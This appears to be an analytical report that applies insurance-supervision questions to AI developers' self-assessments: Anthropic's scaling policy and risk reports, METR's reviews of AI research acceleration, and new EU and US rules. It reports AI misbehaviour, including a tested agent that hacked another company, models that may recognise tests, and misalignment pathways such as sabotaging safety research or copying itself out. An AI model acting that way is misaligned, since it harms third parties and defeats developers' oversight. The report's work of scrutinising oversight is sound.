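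A further problem is that EIOPA counted a case as a near miss only if the supervisor had to intervene. The database therefore includes failures of self-assessment but omits successes, such as an insurer that discovered in its own assessment that it was heading for trouble, raised capital and recovered without help.

The supervisors also reported what had first alerted them. By far the most common signal was falling capital or a low solvency margin, followed by evidence of poor management. Supervisors measure capital more regularly than competence, so they would tend to notice a fall in capital first, even though it usually comes after the mistake that caused it. The finding therefore does not necessarily show that the ordinary capital figures were enough.

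EIOPA's *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2021) extended the database to 219 cases up to 2020. Comparing the number of failures before and after 2016 would still prove little, because 2008 and 2009 dominate the earlier period. About 37% of the life insurers in the original sample got into difficulty in those two years. A rule introduced after the financial crisis could therefore appear to have reduced failures even if it had no effect.

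The papers of an insurer that failed after 2016 would be more informative than its entry in a database. If its last ORSA described the eventual cause of failure and the board did nothing, the firm had a view of its risks but did not use it. If the ORSA omitted the cause, the insurer might have failed even though the board followed it. The insurer might also have identified the risk, bought sensible protection and suffered a loss worse than anyone could reasonably have planned for. Only the first two cases would count against the ORSA, and they would call for different remedies. EIOPA could learn a good deal by also asking supervisors, for each new case, whether the firm's last ORSA had mentioned any of the causes they list.

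### Planning duties in other industries

Other regulators also require firms to study their own hazards and write a plan. Food producers, for example, have to identify the points where their products could become contaminated, and chemical plants have to analyse how an accident could happen. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) named this approach and set out when it should work. Management-based regulation lets firms choose their own measures, whereas other forms of regulation tell them what equipment or method to use, or set a result they must achieve, such as a limit on emissions.

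The main argument for requiring self-assessment is that a firm knows its own operations better than the regulator does. If all firms were alike, a regulator could find the best method and order everyone to adopt it, and if results were easy to measure, it could set a target. Planning duties such as self-assessment suit industries where neither is true. Insurance is a good example, because insurers differ greatly and no supervisor can directly observe whether a firm would survive a one-in-200-year loss.

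Coglianese and Lazer also recognised that firms can produce a plan they don't intend to follow. How much that matters depends on whether the firm gains by solving the problem. An insurer's owners want it to survive, but they can lose no more than its own funds. If a flood costs the river insurer €400 million when it has own funds of €300 million, its owners lose €300 million and its customers, or a guarantee scheme, bear the other €100 million. The owners therefore have good reason to prepare for a flood that costs €200 million, but less reason to prepare for the part of a larger loss that would fall on someone else.

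Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) is the strongest test of a planning requirement outside finance. Some American states required factories to study how they could reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals and to write a plan, but generally did not require them to carry it out. Bennear compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere, about 31,000 in all. Releases fell by roughly 30% more where factories had to plan. The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded.

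This is a large effect for a duty to write a plan, and the duty resembles the ORSA in that the law dictated neither the measures nor the result. The fading is also plausible, because factories find the cheap improvements, such as fixing a leaking valve or reusing a solvent, when they write their first plan and have fewer left to find later. An insurer's first ORSA may likewise be its most useful, although an insurer's risks change more from year to year than a factory's chemistry does.

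Two differences make the result less encouraging for insurers. A factory that found it was wasting chemicals could often save money by acting, whereas an insurer that discovers it has underestimated flood risk usually has to pay for reinsurance or give up sales. American factories also had to publish their chemical releases under a separate federal law, so neighbours and newspapers could use the figures to criticise them, while ORSA reports are confidential. The factories reported those releases themselves, so part of the improvement may reflect changes in how they reported.

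Bennear's result and the two American ORSA studies fit the same explanation quite well. Managers learned something about their own firms by having to assess them, and then did what was profitable. Factories wasted less, insurers became more careful about tax, and some insurers became less careful about their customers. If this is right, self-assessment serves the public best where the firm bears most of the cost of its own mistakes.

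### When the firm's estimate sets its capital

Banks' own risk estimates can be too low when those estimates determine how much capital the banks must hold. Behn, Haselmann and Vig's *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022) studied loans in Germany after Basel II. Because banks moved their loan portfolios to their own models in stages, the study could compare loans under those models with loans still under the standard rules. The models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans under the models had lower reported risk but higher actual default rates than loans under the standard rules.

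The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, so their lending staff apparently knew or suspected that the borrowers were riskier than the models showed. The use test was meant to prevent this practice of keeping one set of figures for regulators and another for business decisions.

Plosser and Santos found a similar pattern in the United States in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018). Several banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the borrower's risk itself. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate, tended to report lower risk than other banks did for the same borrower, so differences between borrowers cannot explain the gap.

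Insurers could do the same with the SCR. Grochola and Schluetter (2023) point out that Solvency II gives insurers a much wider range of options than the Basel rules give banks. Insurers have much less motive to do this in the ORSA because it sets no capital requirement. When the river insurer reduced its assumed correlation from 0.5 to 0.25, its estimated need fell from €260 million to €245 million. That change could have released €15 million of capital under a bank's rules, but under Article 45 the firm's SCR stays at €200 million whichever correlation it chooses.

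Managers may still want to understate risk in the ORSA to defend a dividend or avoid a capital add-on. Hausruckinger and Hanika mention an add-on that the German regulator imposed on the life insurer Signal Iduna in 2023 because of deficiencies in its cyber and IT security. An insurer that has understated risk in its internal model has a further motive, because an honest ORSA would expose the gap between the two figures.

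Removing the motive also means that a firm loses little by ignoring its own assessment. A bank that breaches its capital requirement has to act. The river insurer's capital could fall to 92% of its own estimated needs and it could still pay dividends, as long as it covered its SCR and its directors were willing to disregard their own limit. This may be why so many insurers in the 2015 survey carried out an ORSA without changing how they allocated capital.

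Making the figure binding would increase its consequences for firms, but it might not make them safer even if they reported it honestly. Jia, Wu and Zhao (2020) studied China's reform of its solvency rules. In 2015, each Chinese insurer reported its solvency ratio under both the old and the new system, so the difference between the two ratios measured the extra pressure the reform put on that firm. Among insurers with less capital, greater pressure led to more risk-taking. A firm close to the minimum may gamble on high returns to get clear of it, because its owners have little left to lose.

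None of these studies compares a binding self-assessment with a voluntary or non-binding one in the same industry. The evidence on banks is much stronger than that on the ORSA, and it is a good reason not to turn an insurer's own figure into its capital requirement. It does not show whether directors will pay attention to a figure that has no legal force.

### The case that it is only paperwork

Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) gives a legal explanation of why firms might produce paperwork and change nothing else. American courts and regulators often treated a company more leniently if it had a code of conduct, training and a compliance department. These measures are fairly cheap and easy to observe, but outsiders have difficulty telling whether they prevent wrongdoing. A firm can therefore protect itself from punishment without changing how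 it makes money. Krawiec found little evidence that internal compliance structures reduced misconduct.

Insurers have a similar incentive with the ORSA, since the NAIC suggests that an insurer with a suitable framework may face a lighter examination. Neel and Xu also raise the possibility that a firm might adopt ERM for show while its managers direct money to their own projects. If the ORSA were purely cosmetic, its introduction should have had no effect on tax planning, share-price volatility or violations. The American studies found changes in all three. The rise in violations is particularly hard to explain as cosmetic, because more violations would not impress a regulator. The evidence on violations thus contradicts Krawiec's account of the mechanism but supports her doubt that internal controls make firms behave better.

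Power makes a different complaint in *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009). He argues that managers may follow their risk process sincerely and still learn little from it. ERM grew out of accounting and internal control, so it favours steps that leave a record for an auditor. The organisation ends up with a numerical risk appetite and a trail of approvals that protects everyone from blame. It is much less likely to imagine how its own failure could be connected to the failure of others, which was the danger that mattered in the 2008 financial crisis.

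The studies of tax and violations do not refute this. Both concern risks that a firm can list and cost one at a time, which Power would expect a documented process to handle tolerably well. The 2015 survey is more relevant to his argument. About 40% of insurers applied their stresses only at the start of the projection, which misses risks that build up as the business grows. In the ORSA, 27% did no reverse stress testing, and 40% simply extended their existing tests until the firm failed. The ORSA had prompted 23% of insurers to document their assessment of risk and capital for the first time, but none said that it had led to significant changes that made the documentation more valuable to management.

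Those answers date from the ORSA's first years, and practice has probably improved since. But the British regulator's 2026 exercise exposed a dependence on reinsurers and parent companies, which is the kind of connection Power had in mind.

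## How AI developers assess their own risks

The largest AI developers choose their own methods for assessing their risks and largely judge the results themselves, as insurers do in an ORSA. Their assessments mainly cover catastrophes that would hurt the public, such as an attack with a biological weapon that an AI model helped to make. A developer decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, then tests its models for them. If a model has or might have such an ability, the developer adds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and decides whether to release the model.

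AI developers' assessments of their own risks began as voluntary promises. EU and Californian law now require them from the largest developers, but leave most of the thresholds and methods to the companies.

### From a threshold to a decision

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its procedure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the current one when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. The policy contains four thresholds, which a model or a group of models would cross if it could:

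- significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons
- replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind
- carry out sabotage that made a later catastrophe much more likely, because people relied on it heavily and gave it access to sensitive systems
- fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams, in AI itself or in fields such as weapons development

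For weapons that already exist, Anthropic promises to maintain safeguards including classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), checks on users who are exempt from the classifiers, and rewards for people who find ways around them. The company also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any safeguards. It then estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the model's benefits justify it.

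Anthropic publishes its risk assessment in a report every three to six months. The August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend, presents an argument in eight claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that its monitoring would probably stop much of the harm if they did misbehave. It also lists weaknesses in the argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour in a test poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

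Anthropic rated none of the risks in its August 2026 report above "low". It raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report for security specialists. It kept automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because its models now do so well on the best tests that the tests no longer measure much.

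Anthropic's experts draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve it and decide whether development and release can go ahead. They send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, only after making that decision. Anthropic needs the approval of the board and the Trust only when it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

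The Trust has real power over the company in other ways. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, the trustees can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. They can also demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. At least 200 employees receive the full report, so many people inside the company could criticize a misleading public version. But an executive who is also responsible for the company's commercial success ordinarily decides whether to release a model.

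Crossing a threshold has had weaker consequences since February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy. The earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, adds that Anthropic had always been free to revise its commitments, although readers easily got the impression that it had bound itself.

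The argument about competitors is reasonable, but every developer can make it about the others. Anthropic writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines two levels of danger, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels. If a model reaches one, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the model's general release.

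| | Dangers with defined levels | Who decides | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust receive the report, and approve it in some cases |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | The company's leadership | An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations; a board committee oversees the process |
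| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research | Internal governance bodies, which judge the safety case | Safety staff test models for early warning signs |

Senior management at all three companies can therefore decide on a release without an outsider's consent. The companies' results are also hard to compare. FutureSearch reports that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a summary of the model's tests, lists both of Google's levels for automated AI research as not reached. That result concerns one model, whereas Anthropic's threshold can also depend on how quickly a series of models is improving. If one of these two companies had crossed its threshold and the other had not, an outsider could not tell from that which was further ahead.

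Outside assessments that use the same questions for several companies could help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from misaligned AI agents that these companies use internally.

### The rules in force and those on the way

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm across the EU. A developer can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show that it complies in some other way.

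Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer must look for risks of its own and always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It sets its own criteria for an acceptable risk and may go ahead only if its assessment shows that they are met. It must give the EU's AI Office a report with the results and the reasons for its decision by the time it puts the model on the market. The chapter also generally calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions such as models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

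California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million of annual revenue that trains a sufficiently large model must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment with each new model, and regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

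Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise little. A framework that commits the company to "consider" delaying a release is nearly impossible to break. Publishing the framework partly offsets this incentive, because employees, customers and journalists can see how vague the promise is.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is due to apply from 1 January 2027 and largely follows the Californian model. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident and creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers.

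In the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies made a set of promises to the US government. After a meeting on 3 December (also covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), the companies agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

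Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". Stan points out that the companies agreed to a deadline for hiring auditors but not for completing the audits. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, long before anyone had looked at a model.

| | What the developer must assess | Who sees the result | Sanction |
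|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | Systemic risks, including the four named ones | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | None in the Code. Under the AI Act, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, including from internal use | The public sees summaries for new models; the state's emergency office sees those on internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
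| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Catastrophic risks, much as in California | The public and the new state office | Up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a repeated violation |
| White House Accord | Model safety and compliance with the company's own controls | The external auditor and, if it meets, a board committee | None |

The possible EU fine is by far the largest. A company with $50 billion of turnover could be fined 3% of it, or $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. But a regulator would find it much easier to prove that a developer failed to file a report than that it judged a risk badly, particularly if the developer chose the criteria.

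The US government could check companies' claims with its own tests, but its independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to one of its own offices. A company that disliked a test result might then find it more useful to complain to the White House than to answer the testers.

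### How fast Anthropic was accelerating

The part of Anthropic's risk report on whether AI is speeding up AI development has received unusually close outside scrutiny. If AI is speeding it up, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has built safeguards against them.

Anthropic treats its threshold for automated research as crossed if either of two conditions is met. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the earlier rate, with automation plausibly a substantial cause and a trend that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. The earlier rate is the fastest that Anthropic sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research.

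Doubling the rate of progress squares a year's growth rather than doubling it, because the improvements multiply. Suppose better algorithms and more computing power together normally make a developer's effective computing power 9 times as large in a year. A company progressing at twice that rate would make two years' normal progress in one, so its effective computing power would become 9 × 9 = 81 times as large.

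Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026, a week before the date that the August report covers, to exclude cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI kept it at the old rate, then AI would have doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic decided not to count this because such a trend might continue without accelerating. That reason is defensible, and the company explained the change openly, but it still decided what the threshold meant just before reporting whether it had crossed it.

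In its review of Anthropic's previous report on this subject, the February 2026 edition, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests.

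In the public version of its August report, released on the 14th, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

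METR's staff could read the private version because they were working at Anthropic on a larger study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

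METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, so "less than 2" was accurate, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

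The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so a reader of the private version would have concluded that Anthropic might be on either side of its threshold. The public version hid how close the estimate was, and its readers would have concluded that Anthropic was below the threshold. Anthropic's conclusion may well have been right at the time. Zinner (2026) adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards the view that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

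The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), contains METR's own estimate. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors'.

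METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well this applies to more complex work. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the main estimate, AI added about 0.7 times the earlier pace, out of a total increase of 0.9 times. That alone would not double the pace of progress, but Anthropic's definition requires only that automation be a substantial cause.

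Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's documents, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers speed up. This is a fair concern, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would be useful to competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing, so readers can at least tell how much they have to take on trust.

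METR's earlier review of another part of the August report was less independent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But they worked from the internal report alone, so they could test its reasoning much better than its facts.

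Anthropic was preparing to sell shares during these weeks, and it described the same risk to investors three times. Zinner compares the versions:

| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and might "imminently" meet its threshold |
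| 10 November | It had now met the threshold |

In the last filing, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic bases the decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed from current models. A day earlier, in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is consistent with the filing, which concerns where the research is heading rather than a single model.

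A company has good reason to decide on expectations, because test scores reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waits for proof will act late. The drawback is that expectations are harder for outsiders to check. METR could examine data on past progress, but the material Anthropic removed included some of its forecasts. The filing does not identify the future models or give the expected size and date of the acceleration. A company that can declare a threshold met because of forecasts nobody else can see could also use such forecasts to declare it not met.

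Others thought the observed evidence was already enough. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued on 6 November that METR's findings put Anthropic over the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report. She also explains why a factor of 2 is easy to underestimate. Researchers improve algorithms, while more computing power contributes separately to progress, so doubling the total rate by research alone might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments depend equally on labour and computing power, and computing power grows no faster than before, researchers would need the square of that increase in labour:

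2² = 4 to 3² = 9 times as much.

Cotra puts the figure at perhaps 10 today, because faster research uses up the easiest improvements sooner. The underlying model is very simple and the result is uncertain, but it shows why the public should have known in August that the estimate was close to 2.

Anthropic's filings are also its main public answer to the criticism. The company admitted it had missed an acceleration before and promised further reports while it evaluated what meeting the threshold implied. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue over material misstatements in a share prospectus, which may be why the clearest statement appeared there. A company selling shares also has mixed motives, because rapid progress is a danger it should disclose but also attracts buyers.

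It is hard to say how much METR's work influenced the decision. Before METR published, Anthropic had warned that it might soon meet the threshold. But METR had been inside the company since August, and its staff may well have discussed their findings with Anthropic's researchers.

When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic's policy does not oblige the company to stop, but it calls for ambitious security research, systematic tests for misalignment, better attempts to break its own safeguards, and the recording and analysis of all critical AI development. The policy also requires an outside review when a significantly redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic reached its decision without saying that any current model had crossed it, so it is unclear whether the review requirement applies yet.

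The policy requires a delay only in certain circumstances. One is when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then have to wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it lost its lead.

### Releases that an assessment changed

Developers more often add safeguards to a release than cancel it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against weapons-related misuse. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold requiring them, but after testing it could no longer rule out that the model would give dangerous help. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. These are fairly good examples of an assessment affecting a decision, because the classifiers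 used as safeguards cost money to run and sometimes block harmless questions.

A documented safeguard may not be working, however. ai.rud.is reports that in August Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that no one at the company had noticed for eleven months. Anthropic then changed its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. During those months, it had made decisions that relied on partly missing protection. It deserves some credit for disclosing this. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was initially sceptical of the company's risk reports but came to value them because they contain alarming information that Anthropic did not have to reveal. He adds the condition that the company is not leaving out the worst of it.

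The clearest case of a test interrupting development is OpenAI's pause of parts of its work on a model known as Astra, which the company announced on 7 August 2026, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Internal tests had found significant progress in cybersecurity and in writing software independently, and the newsletter reports that the model crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The pause fits OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards at that level before a model is finished. It was temporary, and by December the company was offering GPT-6.2 Astra to the public.

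Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. X-Risk Daily gives a different kind of reason for this decision. In July, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and surprised officials. The slowdown followed an accident that OpenAI's assessments had apparently failed to prevent. The company also delayed the release of a model that month, citing a safety review. A safety review is a more flattering explanation for a delay than a technical problem, so an outsider would need to see the review's findings before giving that explanation much weight.

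Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the pause by saying that safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development. This concern is close to the one behind the threshold that the company had declared met twenty days earlier, and a pause in releases gives up sales. But a pause in general release does not by itself stop a company from using new models internally, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research mainly concerns internal use.

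## Applying the insurance tests to AI developers' assessments

Someone judging an AI developer's risk assessment can ask much the same questions that a supervisor asks about an ORSA. The table lists seven of them, with the insurance practice behind each and the document to request. The last column shows how far a reader can answer each question about Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report from public documents.

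| Question | Insurance practice | Document to ask for | Public answer for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does it cover risks outside the standard tests? | The ORSA covers all material risks, including those the formula omits | The full list of risks considered, with reasons for leaving any out | Mostly |
| 2. Does it look ahead over the development plan? | The insurer projects its needs over its business plan | Forecasts for the next models and their safeguards | Partly |
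| 3. Did the board steer and challenge it? | Directors set limits beforehand and question assumptions | Board papers, minutes and early drafts | No |
| 4. Did it come before the decision? | The insurer considers a major decision through the ORSA before taking it | Dated drafts and the release approval | Partly |
| 5. Did it alter any option? | The insurer takes the ORSA into account in strategic decisions | The release plan before and after the assessment | Hardly |
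| 6. Did the developer redo it after a significant change? | The insurer reassesses without delay | A dated incident log and the updated assessment | Partly |
| 7. Did an informed outsider read it? | The supervisor receives the results and can demand the papers behind them | The outsider's review and terms of access | Mostly |

AI developers' public documents contain the least information about the board's role in risk assessments and about which decisions changed because of them. In 2017, European supervisors found that insurers were weakest on the same two points.

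### 1. Does it cover risks outside the standard tests?

An outsider can start by comparing the developer's list of risks with its competitors' lists. The core threats in Anthropic's August report are misaligned systems, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. They don't include cyberattacks, which are on the lists of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU Code. Mowshowitz finds this odd but understands the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough by itself. Under its policy, Anthropic handles wider legal requirements in separate documents, so the outsider should check those before concluding that nobody assessed the risk.

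The list within each category needs the same check. The section on misalignment names eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company. Anthropic argues that this list is sufficient. Mowshowitz objects that the company prepared specifically for those eight dangers, so its success with them is weak evidence about a ninth. He also points out that the section concerns deliberate harm by a model, whereas most of the harm he saw in OpenAI's accident this summer was incidental.

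In its February report, Anthropic focused on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". A short list is defensible, but outsiders need to know what the company left off. The policy requires Anthropic to publish its criteria for choosing threats, though a list of the threats it considered and rejected would be more useful.

### 2. Does it look ahead over the development plan?

The August report covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. Its misalignment section deals only with those models and how they might corrupt later ones. The policy also calls for a forward-looking part, but this concerns how Anthropic will monitor and reduce the risks, not how large they will become.

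This is a serious gap if Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier pace. Its reports can be six months apart, and in six months its models would improve as much as they once did in a year.

Anthropic publishes more about its future safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in February 2026 the company set out to build an internal method of getting past its weapons classifiers that would find at least as much as all the participants in its public reward programme. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and the company finished in October. An outsider can check a dated goal like this much as a supervisor checks an insurer's old forecasts.

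But a list of planned safeguards resembles an insurer's plan for buying reinsurance without a forecast of how many homes it will insure along the river. Anthropic does make comparable forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which included forecasts about a future model.

### 3. Did the board steer and challenge it?

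Anthropic's executives normally approve the report before the board and the Trust receive it. The board is involved earlier, though, because it approves changes to the policy that contains the thresholds. This is similar to an insurer's board setting its limit before it sees the results. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report, and thinks it should request one next time.

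None of this shows whether a director questioned an assumption. An outsider would need minutes as detailed as the river insurer's to find that out. Anthropic (2026) ends its annual public benefit report with a commentary from the Trust, but this is a poor substitute for minutes because it is written for publication.

Challenge by employees is easier to see. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with a review by two colleagues and another by METR. The August report also contains a review by Claude. According to Mowshowitz, Claude shared his concern that a company that knows how it will measure a model's behaviour is likely to manage the model towards that measure. The concern is sensible, but a model's opinion is weak evidence about whether such models are trustworthy. Reviewers also lack a director's power to refuse to approve a plan.

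### 4. Did it come before the decision?

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule rather than with each model. By 14 August it was already using or selling the models in that month's report, so the published report came too late to inform the decisions to do so. Anthropic's policy requires it to review any decision made between reports to start using a model internally, and to discuss whether that decision still seems reasonable. This review is useful, but an ORSA is meant to inform decisions such as acquisitions before the insurer makes them.

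An outsider should therefore look for the assessments Anthropic made before each release. The August report describes a review before internal use, and the company publishes a system card (a document on a model's abilities and safety) with new models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) dates its observations to 23 September, almost seven weeks before it published them from the system card. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

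The evidence for Claude Opus 4.6 is weaker, because Anthropic planned to publish its sabotage assessment shortly after the launch. The company may have finished the analysis before its executives approved the release, but an outsider would need the dated draft they had at the time to confirm that.

### 5. Did it alter any option?

The August report disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not plan to release it, but was not slowing development broadly. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, but was only about a month's progress ahead on a general index of abilities. The assessment may have changed the company's release plans, but Mowshowitz suggests a more ordinary explanation, that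 Anthropic may have built Model 2 for internal work. He also considers it possible that the company thought it too dangerous to release.

A release plan from before the assessment would show whether the assessment changed the decision. If Anthropic had intended to sell Model 2 and dropped that plan after the risk team reported, the assessment had an effect. If it never intended to sell the model, the decision not to sell it is no evidence of caution. Withholding the model from customers also does little to reduce the risks of internal use.

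Anthropic's pause in general releases on 30 November is a better example of a costly change. An outsider still needs the internal papers to learn which finding led to the pause and what result would allow releases to resume.

### 6. Did the developer redo it after a significant change?

Anthropic's policy calls for an extra analysis when the company releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed in public, or when it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish. Both triggers concern new models, so an accident or a failed safeguard does not set off an extra analysis. The 30 days start only when Anthropic reaches its own conclusion, while the river insurer's trigger, a loss above €30 million, leaves much less room for delay.

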